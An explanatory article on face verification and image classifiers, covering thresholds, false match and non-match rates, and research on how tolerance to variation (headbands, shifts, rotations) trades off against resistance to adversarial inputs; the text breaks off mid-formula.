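# Tolerance for unusual inputs and security against adversarial attack in recognition systems

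## How a recognition system decides whom to accept

Face verification is the automatic comparison of a person's face with a stored record to check that they are who they claim to be. Phones use it for unlocking, and border kiosks use it to compare travelers with their passport photographs. Photographs of the same person always differ somewhat, so every such system must tolerate some variation. For example, a phone may wrongly reject a user who set up face unlock bareheaded and now wears a headband. This is a minor problem, because the user can take the headband off or type a passcode. The developer can fix it by training the system on many pictures of people in headbands, until a headband barely affects the result. But a system that accepts its user in almost any headband may also accept a stranger wearing one printed with a pattern designed to get them accepted.

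How much variation should a recognition system accept when an attacker can produce some of that variation at will? Does every extra allowance for the user also help the attacker? Here, *tolerance* means still giving the right answer when a legitimate input looks or sounds unusual, and *adversarial security* means resisting inputs designed to cause a wrong answer.

Recognition systems also reject legitimate users for stranger reasons than headbands. In *A Tale of Two Errors*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), agency fingerprint researcher Greg Fiumara describes being rejected by a row of airport face recognition kiosks. A kiosk in a corner finally worked because it was easier there to block the light reflecting off Fiumara's shaved head.

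### From a photograph to a decision

The process starts with enrolment, when the phone takes pictures of the user from several angles. A neural network turns these pictures into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is often several hundred long, and the phone stores it as the user's *template*. The developer has already trained the network on many other people's faces to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people.

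At each later attempt the camera captures a new picture. Software finds and aligns the face, the same network computes a new embedding, and a comparison step reduces the new embedding and the template to a single similarity score. If the score reaches the *threshold*, the phone unlocks. Write f for the network, t for the template, s for the comparison and T for the threshold. The system accepts a picture x when

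s(f(x), t) ≥ T.

This rule accepts any input that scores T or more, regardless of whether it shows a headband or even a face. Some systems instead train a small classifier for each user to separate that user's samples from other people's, but these also decide by checking whether a score crosses a threshold.

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) describes the threshold as a setting that the system's owner chooses to carry out a policy. It also lists two components that real products add around the comparison: a quality check, which can trigger a request for a better picture, and an attack detector, which is meant to distinguish a live face from a photograph or a mask.

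All of this concerns *verification*, in which the user claims one identity and the system makes one comparison. In *identification*, the system searches a database, comparing one face with everybody in it, and returns the likely matches. A search produces more errors because it makes more comparisons. If one in a million comparisons between different people gives a wrong match, a search through 12 million records, the size of the gallery in some of Grother's demonstrations, would return about twelve wrong matches for a person who is not in it. This is a rough estimate because, as NIST cautions, real search systems are more complex than a series of single comparisons. The headband case and most of what follows concern verification.

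### The two errors and the curve between them

A verification system can make two kinds of error. The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons with other people's ordinary inputs that the system wrongly accepts. The *false non-match rate* is the share of comparisons with the right user's inputs that it wrongly rejects. Many papers call these "false acceptance" and "false rejection", though strictly those terms apply to whole transactions, which may include several tries.

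Suppose that a tester runs 1,000 comparisons between strangers and a template, and 200 comparisons between users and their own templates, with scores from 0 to 1. The (invented) results might look like this:

| Threshold | Strangers accepted, of 1,000 | False match rate | Right users rejected, of 200 | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80 | 8% | 2 | 1% |
| 0.60 | 30 | 3% | 6 | 3% |
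| 0.70 | 5 | 0.5% | 16 | 8% |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.1% | 40 | 20% |

Each row is a possible *operating point*, which is a threshold together with the error rates it produces. Plotting one rate against the other for every threshold gives the detection error trade-off curve, which NIST devised in the late 1990s. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve contains the same information. At a threshold of 0.60, both rates are 3%, and this shared value is the *equal error rate*. Researchers like it because it summarizes the curve in one number. Hardly anyone would set a phone to this threshold, since one stranger in 33 could unlock it.

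Owners usually accept more rejections in return for fewer false matches, because a rejected user can try again or use a passcode. NIST's 2025 digital identity guidelines require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better and recommend a false non-match rate below 5%. Current algorithms can do far better on good pictures. An Iris ID algorithm that ranked 112th in one category of NIST's tests of more than 350 algorithms wrongly rejected 1.08% of legitimate users at a false match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

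Such figures hold for the pictures in the test. Face recognition works within what Grother calls a "capture envelope", a set of limits on pose, lighting, blur, covering of the face and so on. Pictures outside the envelope can cause false matches as well as false non-matches. In Grother's data, both kinds of error rose as faces turned away from the camera, and pictures shrunk to 32 by 24 pixels produced high scores between different people. An unusual input can therefore be a security problem even if nobody designed it as an attack. Grother advises keeping anomalous inputs out of the network altogether.

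### Why a low false match rate does not show resistance to attack

Testers measure the false match rate by comparing ordinary pictures of many people with templates that belong to other people. Specialists call the people in these pictures zero-effort impostors because they aren't trying to get in, and NIST's limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to this case. The international standard for these tests, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), excludes people who deliberately try to subvert the system. NIST says it allows biometrics only alongside a physical authenticator, such as a device the user holds, in part because the false match rate doesn't account for deliberate attacks. It adds that a face is not secret, since anyone can take a picture of it.

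The false match rate measures how often a random stranger's face scores T or more, but an attacker needs only one input they can produce to score that high. This problem is more basic than a missing test category. Even when nobody crafts an input, the probability of a false match depends on who the person is. Apple gives a figure of about one in a million for its Face ID, as Grother reports, but warns that the probability is higher for twins and for siblings who look like the user. An average over strangers is a poor guide to the risk from someone who can also choose the picture, the lighting and the headband.

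*On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs* (Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar, 2020) gives a toy example of a system that measures one feature, on a scale from 0 to 1. All the user's samples fall below 0.5 and everybody else's fall above it, so a boundary at 0.5 classifies every sample correctly. Yet an attacker who submits a random number between 0 and 1 gets in half the time. Real systems use many features and the example exaggerates the problem, but Zhao and colleagues found that random inputs succeeded more often than the false match rate would suggest on several systems that they rebuilt. The attacker needs a way to bypass the camera and send data straight to the system, which is hard on a well-built phone.

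For this reason some test schemes measure attacks separately. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* sets a false acceptance rate of 1 in 50,000 for phones. For the strongest of its three classes, it also allows an overall acceptance rate of up to 7% for spoofs, such as printed photographs and masks of the user. One phone can meet both limits, even though the second is 3,500 times the first, because the first covers other people presenting their own biometrics and the second covers attackers imitating the user.

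The Android procedure contains a small real-life example of the headband problem. Android notes that face models are typically more permissive when the face is at an acute angle, to suit users who hold the phone in front of them with the camera pointing up. Because an attacker might exploit this allowance, Android recommends testing photographs of the user at that angle as well. These tests cover only copies of the user's face, not designed patterns, which Android considers a plausible future threat to phones that sense depth.

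### Moving the threshold and retraining the model

Suppose the user's headband pictures score about 0.65 and the threshold is 0.70, so the phone rejects them. There are two obvious remedies, which people often conflate.

The owner can lower the threshold. Define the *acceptance region* as the set of all possible inputs that the system would accept as a given user:

A(T) = {x : s(f(x), t) ≥ T}.

Zhao and colleagues define the region over embeddings or other features, but the idea is the same. If the owner lowers T from 0.70 to 0.60, the system still accepts every input that scored 0.70 or more, and the region grows to include every input that scored between 0.60 and 0.70. In the table above, the false match rate rises from 0.5% to 3%, and the additional strangers accepted need not be wearing headbands. The change also helps an attacker, because every input that worked before still works and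 the target score is now lower.

The developer can instead retrain the network on more varied pictures. This changes f and therefore the score of every possible input, so no such guarantee holds in either direction. The new acceptance region might contain all of the old one plus many headband pictures, including the stranger's. It might also be smaller. When Zhao and colleagues retrained their classifiers with artificial noise added as examples to reject, the region tightened around the user's real samples, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. Or the region might change shape. A network that learns to rely less on the hairline and more on the eyes and nose could start accepting the user in a headband and stop accepting a stranger with a similar hairline.

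An example in Grother's lecture suggests how much more a better model can achieve than a lower threshold. Grother ran four algorithms on two photographs of John Lennon taken roughly five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them. To accept the pair, an owner would have had to lower the threshold until the false match rate was 0.2% for one algorithm and 48% for the other. The other two algorithms, from 2024 and 2025, matched the pair at a false match rate below 5 in 10 million. The algorithms came from different companies, so the example does not isolate the effect of retraining, but it does show that a system can tolerate more variation without falsely matching more ordinary strangers.

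In Grother's example, one strong match scored 0.4118 and the other 6803.72 because the scores were on different scales, so a threshold has meaning only for its own model. After retraining, the developer has to recompute the templates and choose T again, usually to restore the old false match rate. That rate can stay the same while the acceptance region expands into places where no ordinary stranger's picture falls, and an attacker wearing a specially designed headband might reach those places.

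### Adversarial inputs and the word "robustness"

An *adversarial input* is one that someone has designed or optimised to make the system err. It may be a physical object in front of the camera, such as a patterned headband, or a digitally altered picture that the attacker feeds into the system after the camera stage. It need not look strange. A garish headband from a holiday market is not adversarial, even if it causes the phone to make errors, because nobody designed it for that purpose.

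An attacker may try to fool a face recognition system by impersonation or evasion. In *impersonation*, the attacker wants to be accepted as someone else, for example to unlock that person's phone, and so tries to raise the score against that person's template to T or above. In *evasion*, which some authors call obfuscation, the attacker wants not to be recognised, for example in a police search, and so tries to push the score against their own record below T. Tolerance may affect the two attacks in opposite ways, because a network that recognises people through sunglasses and headbands at least makes the simplest forms of evasion harder.

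The usual term, "robustness", hides much of the conflict between tolerating unusual inputs and resisting attacks. *On the Robustness of Face Recognition Algorithms Against Attacks and Bias* (Singh, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) defines robustness as the ability to handle both intentional and unintentional variation. The review includes hats, scarves and sunglasses both as things people wear innocently and as tools of disguise. In verification, however, these two kinds of variation can require opposite decisions. To tolerate a headband on the real user, a system must accept more inputs, but to resist an impersonator wearing one, it must reject some that look much the same.

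What it means to claim that a face system is "robust to headbands" therefore depends on who wore them in the test. If they were users trying to unlock their own phones, their false non-match rate measures the system's tolerance for unusual inputs. Security against adversarial attack is measured by the *attack success rate*, which is the share of deliberate attacks that the system accepts, for a stated kind of attack and a stated limit on effort or attempts.

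## How tolerance for variation can help an attacker

For a system that just adds up weighted pixels, we can calculate how much an attacker gains from tolerance in a few lines of arithmetic. Real face networks are far more complicated, and all the numbers in the following example are invented.

### A headband in a linear system

Let x be the pixel values of a picture and w a list of weights, one per pixel, that the developer has fitted to one user. The system multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds up the results and accepts the picture if the total reaches the threshold T:

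w·x ≥ T.

A headband covers a set of pixels S and can make each of them lighter or darker by up to e. Changing pixel i by e moves the score by e|wᵢ|, so the most that any headband can move the score is

B = e × (the sum of |wᵢ| over the pixels in S).

An attacker gains this much by printing a pattern that lightens every covered pixel that has a positive weight and darkens every covered pixel that has a negative one. The reverse pattern lowers the score by the same amount. Suppose B is 0.20, the user scores 0.80 bareheaded, and a stranger scores 0.45.

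| Picture | Score | Result at T = 0.70 | Result at T = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, bareheaded | 0.80 | accepted | accepted |
| User in the least favorable headband | 0.60 | rejected | accepted |
| Stranger, bareheaded | 0.45 | rejected | rejected |
| Stranger in an optimised headband | 0.65 | rejected | accepted |

The owner has to lower the threshold from 0.70 to 0.60 to accept the user in any headband, and the system then also accepts the stranger in an optimised headband. Without the headband, the stranger still scores 0.15 below the new threshold, so a test on bareheaded strangers could easily miss the problem.

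Write u for the user's bareheaded score and v for the stranger's. Accepting the user in every headband requires T ≤ u − B, and rejecting the stranger in every headband requires T > v + B. Both are possible only if

u − v > 2B.

B is doubled because a headband can lower the user's score as well as raise the stranger's. Here u − v is 0.35 and 2B is 0.40, so no threshold works. If B were 0.15, any threshold above 0.60 and no higher than 0.65 would work. The developer therefore has to widen the gap between the two people's scores or reduce the headband's effect on them.

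Accepting the user in *any* headband is a severe requirement, though. Suppose the headband covers 400 pixels, each of which can move the score by 0.0005. An optimised pattern moves the score by the full 0.20, while a pattern that lightens or darkens each pixel at random typically moves it by only about 0.01 (0.0005 times the square root of 400), because most of the changes cancel out. A plain dark headband darkens all the pixels together, so its effect falls somewhere in between, depending on how far the positive and negative weights balance. An owner who only wants to accept the user in headbands people actually wear may not need to lower the threshold much, if at all.

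### A system that ignores the forehead

The developer could instead retrain the system so that every pixel in S has a weight of zero, which makes B zero too. The user then gets the same score with or without a headband, and the attacker gains nothing from the pattern. In this respect, the system is both more tolerant and more secure.

The drawback is that the system loses whatever the forehead and hairline contributed to telling people apart. Suppose that 0.60 of the user's score of 0.80 came from the rest of the face and 0.20 from the forehead, and that the user has a sibling who scored 0.58 on the rest of the face and 0.02 on the forehead. Their scores used to differ by 0.20 and now differ by 0.02. An ordinary change of lighting could easily move either score by more than that, so the sibling may get in without wearing anything special.

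Training a neural network to ignore a variation can also make it worse at telling classes apart. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) compares a network's internal features for clean pictures with its features for attacked versions of the same pictures. A simple penalty on any difference made the two almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9985 out of 1, but left the features less able to separate one class from another. A redesigned method achieved both high similarity and high accuracy. The network could ignore the attacks without giving up useful evidence because they were small, designed changes that carried no information about what the picture showed. A forehead does carry some evidence of identity, so a system that learns to ignore it loses that evidence, whatever the training method.

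### Shift invariance and the shrinking margin

*Invariance* means giving the same output when an input changes in a given way. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) proved in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that invariance to shifts can make a classifier much easier to attack, even though it looks harmless, since a face that moves three pixels to the left is still the same face.

The proof starts with a linear classifier that sorts pictures of d pixels into two classes. The classifier must give the same answer for every circular shift of a picture, in which pixels that leave one edge reappear at the opposite one. Averaging all d shifted versions of a picture produces a uniform gray at the picture's mean brightness, because each position receives each pixel value exactly once. The classifier is linear, so its score for this gray image is the average of its scores for the shifted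 versions. If those scores all fall on one side of the boundary, the gray image's score does too.

So a classifier that sorts every shifted picture correctly must also sort the gray averages correctly, and they differ only in brightness. Any unevenness in the weights makes the score vary from one shift to the next, which brings some versions closer to the boundary. The best weights are therefore all equal, and the classifier measures nothing but average brightness. The margin, which is the gap between the classes along the direction of the weights, is then the difference in

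(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d) / √d

between the closest members of the two classes.

Singla and colleagues apply this to what may be the simplest case, in which each class is a single image, one of a white dot on gray and the other of a black dot on gray. The background has value 0, the white dot 1 and the black dot −1. If the dots stay in one place, the images differ by 2 in one pixel and the margin is 2. If the classifier must accept every shift, only the images' pixel totals, 1 and −1, matter, and the margin falls to 2/√d, where d is the number of pixels. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the margin is 2/28, or about 0.071.

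An attacker has to cover half the margin to reach the boundary. For the ordinary classifier, this takes a change of size 1, which erases the dot and leaves a plain gray image. For the shift-invariant classifier, the attacker can darken each of the 784 pixels by about 0.0013, which brings the total brightness to zero but leaves the dot looking white. The attack is easier on larger images because the attacker can spread the change over more pixels.

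The result extends to some neural networks. Singla and colleagues studied two-layer networks trained on one image and its negative. The networks were infinitely wide, which makes them easier to analyse. A fully connected network, in which every unit has its own weight for every pixel, has a margin that does not shrink as the picture gets larger. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position. If it then averages the results over the whole picture, it separates the two images by total brightness, with the smaller margin. When networks of finite width were trained on the two dots, an attack needed a change of size close to 1 for the fully connected network and roughly 1/√d for the convolutional one, as the theory predicted.

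### Tests on larger sets of pictures

Two dots are much simpler than a face, so the researchers then used standard image collections. MNIST contains small gray pictures of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains clothing in the same format. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, CIFAR-10 small color photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet larger photographs in 1,000 classes. For each network, they measured how often the predicted label stayed the same when an image was shifted. They then attacked the networks by *projected gradient descent*, which changes the pixels in repeated small steps that increase the network's error while keeping the total change within a set limit.

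| Comparison | Labels unchanged by a shift: less invariant networks | Labels unchanged by a shift: more invariant networks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, fully connected against convolutional | 16–21% | 100%, by construction |
| MNIST, one design with no padding or the most padding | 18% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 29% (Sparse-MLP), 35% (AlexNet) | over 75% (ResNets) |
| ImageNet, convolutional networks | 78% (AlexNet) | over 85% (the others) |
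| ImageNet, vision transformers against ResNets | 78% and 84% | 87% and 88% |

In every row, the less invariant networks were more robust to attack. The same was true on SVHN, where ResNets classified clean pictures much more accurately than fully connected networks but attacked pictures less accurately, especially when the attacks were strong.

The second row is the best evidence that shift invariance itself is responsible, because the researchers kept the filters and training the same and varied only the padding around the picture, which controls how far the network can treat all positions alike. The other rows compare designs that differ in many ways. For example, AlexNet is older and less accurate than a ResNet. Singla and colleagues addressed one rival explanation, a training aid called batch normalization, by showing that AlexNet also resisted attacks better than networks without batch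 normalization, but many other differences remain.

They also compared the networks on two artificial datasets and found that the effect reversed in the second. In the first, each class consisted of random vectors at right angles to one another. A change of average size 0.113 was enough to fool a fully connected network trained on 50 vectors per class, while 0.033 was enough for a shift-invariant one. In the second, the classes were waves of odd and even frequencies. Fooling the fully connected network took a change of 0.129, while fooling the shift-invariant one took 0.272, about twice as much.

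The difference arises because shifting a random vector can move it close to the other class, while shifting a wave produces a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, which were already in its class. In a further test without shift invariance, networks became harder to fool as the researchers moved the two classes apart, and the number of independent directions in the data mattered little. They tentatively conclude that shift invariance makes a network easier to fool when it shrinks the margin between classes. This suggests checking whether the variations a face system accepts in its user bring that user's pictures closer to other people's.

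Later work supports this more conditional view. Ordinary convolutional networks are not perfectly shift-invariant, partly because they shrink their internal maps by skipping values, which can turn fine detail into false coarse patterns. In *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023) replaced this step with one that avoids the false patterns. Under a strong attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 75.1% in one type of network and by two to three points in two others, but fell from 68.8% to 68.0% in a fourth. The study did not isolate the effect of shift invariance, so it is only indirect evidence against a general rule that more invariance means less security. In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) found that some networks designed to handle rotation and changes of scale resisted attacks better than ordinary ones, while others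 did not.

Invariance can block an attack completely if the attacker can make only the changes that the system ignores. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) presents a network whose output is guaranteed not to change under any shift of the picture, even by a fraction of a pixel, so an attacker who can only move the picture gains nothing. The guarantee lowered accuracy on ordinary test pictures by 1.08%. The system with zero weights on the forehead is protected against headbands in the same way. This kind of protection does not stop an attacker who can change the pixels in some other way.

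### Failing to notice a change that matters

So far, the attacker has been looking for a small change that alters the system's answer. A system can also be too tolerant in a more direct sense, by keeping its answer after the picture has changed to show something else.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines the two faults. In both, the attacker starts with a picture x that the model classifies correctly and changes it into a new picture x* within a distance ε of x.

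- In a *sensitivity adversarial example*, the model changes its answer although x* should still have its original label.
- In an *invariance adversarial example*, the model keeps its answer although people would now give x* a different label.

In face verification, an attacker might add a faint pattern to a photograph of a stranger until the system accepts it as the user, which exploits excessive sensitivity. Or the attacker might start with a photograph of the user and gradually replace the features with the stranger's while the system goes on accepting it, which exploits excessive invariance. In both cases the system accepts a picture of a stranger. If the change can be any size, the same picture can be an example of both faults, depending on which photograph the attacker starts from. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) made this point in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*,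 which introduced the idea of invariance-based examples.

To show how much a picture can change without changing a network's answer, Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that can run backwards. It converts a picture's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers, from which it can reconstruct the picture exactly. It uses only 1,000 of these numbers, one for each ImageNet class, to choose its answer. The researchers combined the 1,000 class numbers from one picture with the unused numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 outputs as the first. The classifier's error rate on ordinary pictures was 29.5%, close to that of standard networks such as ResNet-18 (30.4%). The researchers also produced nearly the same effect in a standard ResNet-152 by adjusting pixels step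 by step.

The researchers blame the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to name the class but not for using all of it. In one test, they added a single pixel to each MNIST digit, placed so that its position indicated the digit's class. A standard network trained on these pictures made no errors on them. When the researchers removed the pixel and left the digits unchanged, the network got 74% of them wrong. In another version, a background texture indicated the class, and the error rate was 88% after the researchers shuffled the textures. A face recognition system could fail in the same way if each person wore the same headband in all of their training pictures.

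As a remedy, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier to guess the class from the unused numbers, and trained the main network to make that guess as hard as possible. This pushes evidence about the class into the numbers the main network uses to classify. In the reversible network, it cut the error rate from 57% to 35% in the pixel test and from 74% to 60% in the texture test. The network still got most of the digits wrong in the texture test.

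### Why a simple distance forces a choice

Research on adversarial security usually limits how far an attacker may change a picture. Under one common rule, no pixel may change by more than ε. In *adversarial training*, the network learns from pictures altered to be as misleading as possible within that limit, so that it gives the same answer for all pictures within it. This makes sense only if all those pictures still show the same thing.

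Tramèr and colleagues explain that when the distance measure disagrees with human judgement, no single training radius prevents both excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance. Let ε* be the distance from a picture to the nearest one that people would put in a different class. People would still put some pictures farther away than ε* in the original class. If the developer trains for a radius no larger than ε*, the model may misclassify those farther pictures, so it remains too sensitive. If the developer chooses a larger radius, the model learns to give the same answer for the nearby picture that people would put in the other class, so it becomes too invariant.

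The paper illustrates this with an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the picture by the same distance as adding random noise too faint to notice. Similarly, a headband can change many pixels by a large amount without changing who the person is, while replacing the user's eyes and nose with a sibling's may change fewer pixels by less. A radius wide enough to include the user wearing a headband may therefore include the sibling as well.

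A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect one is as hard to construct as a perfect recogniser. If a measure always put pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes, a system could recognise every picture correctly by storing one example of each class and choosing the nearest. Face verification already works much like this, since it compares a new embedding with a stored template. The network acts as a learned measure of distance, and an attacker looks for cases where that measure differs from human judgement.

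### A guarantee that people disagreed with

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST because it was the only image collection on which anyone had trained models to withstand large changes. For each of 100 digits, a program searched for a similar-looking digit of another class, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then blended the original toward that digit, changing no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the same limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. At least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37% of the automated examples and for 88% of the handmade ones.

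For 87% of the test digits, the developers of one tested model had proved that it would give the correct label and that no change within the 0.4 limit could alter its answer. On the automated examples, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but it agreed with the people who labelled the altered digits on only about 60% of them (the paper gives both 60% and 63%). On the handmade examples, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the model's answer will stay the same, and in many of these pictures the right answer had changed.

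Other defended models had the same weakness. On the automated examples that had changed people's judgments, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time, compared with 8% to 27% for five defended networks. Three of those five had not been built for changes of that size, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to them. The researchers therefore trained a series of networks that differed only in the radius of their adversarial training. The larger the radius, the less often the network agreed with people, and even a radius below 0.1 reduced agreement somewhat.

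The training also made networks more vulnerable to changes larger than those it protected against. A network trained for a radius of 0.3 classified 92% of digits correctly under ordinary attacks of that size, but only 7% under attacks of size 0.4. Training for a radius of just 0.2 made a network more vulnerable to invariance examples of size 0.3 and above.

*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) reports the same conflict in a different MNIST network. Adversarial training raised the network's accuracy on ordinary attacks from 0% to 88.9% but lowered its accuracy on handmade invariance examples from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both kinds of example gave more even results, 79% on ordinary attacks and 71% on invariance examples, but neither matched the best result for its kind. This combined training needs people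 to label the altered digits, because the program that generated them often assigned the wrong labels.

### What data augmentation can do about both faults

Tramèr and colleagues argue that an excessively invariant model can do well on ordinary test pictures because the data are narrow. MNIST digits are all centered and straightened, which creates shortcuts that would not work on digits in general. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, and changes of up to 0.4 per pixel barely affect that number. A model that relies on such a shortcut gives the same answer after large changes to the picture, including some that turn the digit into a different one.

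In their mathematical example, one feature determines the class and takes the value ½ or −½. A second feature takes the value 1 or −1 and matches the class almost perfectly in the training data, but hardly at all outside it. Many other features each carry a very weak signal. A classifier trained only for accuracy uses these weak signals, so an attacker can mislead it by changing all of them slightly at once. A classifier that uses only the second feature withstands changes of up to 0.99, but a change of just over ½ to the first feature can alter the true class while the classifier's prediction stays the same.

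Data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training examples, could fix both faults here. If every feature except the first takes random values in those copies, the weak signals and the shortcut stop predicting the class, and only the true feature is left to learn from. Similarly, a developer could train a face recognition system on images of each person in many different headbands, so that no particular headband predicts who is wearing it. Unlike lowering a threshold, this kind of tolerance removes a cue that an attacker might have used.

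The remedy only partly worked. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks on digits they had slightly rotated and shifted before adding the misleading noise. These networks agreed with people on the invariance examples more often than networks trained on the noise alone, but those trained to resist large changes still did worse than an undefended network. The method also requires the developer to know which variations are irrelevant. In the mathematical example, this is known by definition, but a hairline reflects both styling and identity.

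### From digits to photographs

None of these experiments on excessive invariance used faces. The argument about distance applies to any kind of picture, but the MNIST percentages do not apply to photographs, because models can withstand far larger changes on MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues expected the conflict to appear on photographs once models became more resistant, and they noted that some CIFAR-10 defenses already aimed to withstand changes large enough to alter what a picture shows.

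*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence of this even at the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 per pixel, about a thirteenth of the 0.4 in the MNIST tests. The researchers trained a model that classified 73.7% of attacked pictures correctly, a record at the time. They then examined the 2,629 attacked pictures that it got wrong, with help from three members of the team and the language model GPT-4. In 727 of them, the original label no longer fitted. In 39% of those 727, the model and most of the people made the same wrong choice, because the attack had produced a convincing picture of something else. The researchers estimate that people would get only about 90% of all the attacked pictures right. The figures are rough because there were so few raters, but they suggest that a perfect score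 on this benchmark would require a model to be too invariant.

Excessive invariance also occurs in networks not trained to resist attacks. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, made large, visible changes to pictures while adjusting them so that the model kept its original label. On CIFAR-10, the model still gave that label every time, with almost complete confidence, even though many of the pictures had become colored noise. A second network, standing in for human viewers, recognized only 48.5% of the altered pictures, and a pilot with five people also found a large gap between people and the model. Adversarial training did nothing to prevent the attack. Unlike the altered digits, most of these pictures no longer show anything recognizable, so they are better evidence of how much meaningless input a model will accept than of whether it confuses one object with another.

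The attack worked best when Borji had full access to the model. A second model gave the intended label to about 97% of the altered pictures on MNIST, 36% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet. So an attacker would usually need the target model or a close copy of it to attack realistic photographs.

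## What training experiments show about the conflict

Many of the comparisons so far are between network designs that differ in many ways at once. In a training experiment, researchers can use the same design throughout, change only the training, and measure both tolerance and adversarial security.

Some of these experiments train a network for tolerance and then attack it, while others train it against attacks and then test its tolerance. A loss in one kind of experiment does not imply a loss in the other. For example, training a phone on many headbands might make it vulnerable to specially patterned ones, but training it against patterned headbands might not affect its tolerance for plain ones.

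### Training on rotated pictures, then attacking

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, trained networks on pictures rotated at random by up to 30 degrees either way, then up to 60, and so on up to 180. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (slightly larger ones in 200 classes). For each network they measured how often the predicted label stayed the same under a random rotation and under an attack by projected gradient descent. As the range of rotations in training grew, labels changed less often under rotation and more often under attack. The same happened when they used shifts instead of rotations, and in networks designed to handle rotation.

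On MNIST, when attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3, accuracy fell from about 65% for a network trained on upright digits to 20% for one trained on all rotations, according to the supplement to *Can we have it all?*. The average change needed to reach the decision boundary fell from about 5 to less than 4. Singla and colleagues found a similar drop in margin for shifts. But digits may exaggerate the effect, because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, and a network that must recognise both at any angle has few features to distinguish them.

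On CIFAR-10, with an attack of only 2/255 per pixel, the share of labels that stayed the same under attack fell by more than 50% in the network trained on all rotations. At the usual limit of 8/255, a network with ordinary training classified only 0.05% of attacked pictures correctly, and the one trained on all rotations classified none correctly. In this experiment, tolerance weakened networks that already had very little security, and the difference mattered only against weak attacks.

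The result also depends on the type of attack. Kamath's attacks altered pixels, whereas Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that networks designed to handle rotation were significantly less vulnerable than regular ones to geometric attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### A proof of the conflict, and its limits

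Kamath and colleagues also proved that the two properties conflict in a simple artificial case. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the correct label (1 or −1) with probability p, and d weak features, each only slightly related to the label. A "rotation" moves the weak features around in a circle and leaves the strong one in place, like the center of a turning picture. The attacker can change every feature by up to 4/√d, which is just enough to make the weak features look like they came from the other class.

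Suppose a classifier gets at least 1 − η of the attacked inputs right. Then it gets at most

ηp / (1 − p)

of the rotated inputs right. Conversely, if it gets at least 1 − η of the rotated inputs right, it gets at most

1 − (1 − p)(1 − η) / p

of the attacked inputs right.

The two limits can be very different. When p = 0.9, a classifier that gets 95% of attacked inputs right can get at most 45% of rotated inputs right, but one that gets 95% of rotated inputs right might get up to 89% of attacked inputs right. If the strong feature is less reliable, with p = 0.6, the second limit drops to 37%.

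A classifier can also do fairly well at both simply by using only the strong feature. When p = 0.9, it is right 90% of the time, whether someone rotates the input or attacks it, provided d is large enough that the attacker cannot reverse that feature. The conflict starts when the developer wants more accuracy than the strong feature can provide and has to get it from the weak ones. This suggests that a face system's ability to do well at both depends heavily on how accurately it can identify a person from the parts of the face unaffected by headbands or printed patterns.

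### Training against attacks, then checking tolerance

Kamath and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, training networks against progressively larger pixel changes. The networks became less likely to keep the same label when a picture was rotated or shifted. The effect on accuracy for rotated pictures could be small, however. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified 33.1% of randomly rotated pictures correctly, compared with 34.0% for an ordinary one. Accuracy on upright pictures fell much more, from 92.9% to 80.1%.

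Adversarial training can do more damage when the training pictures contain a shortcut, such as water behind every duck. Researchers call such cues *spurious* features, and call the cues that determine the answer *core* features. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training often makes networks rely more on spurious features. Many researchers had blamed these features for networks' weakness to attack, which would suggest that adversarial training reduces this reliance.

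Their explanation starts with a linear model that predicts a number from core and spurious features, which follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Let σ² be the model's ordinary squared error, ε the attacker's limit and ‖θ‖ a measure of the size of the model's weights. The expected squared error under the worst attack is then

c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖)², where c₁ = √(2/π) and c₂ = 1 − c₁².

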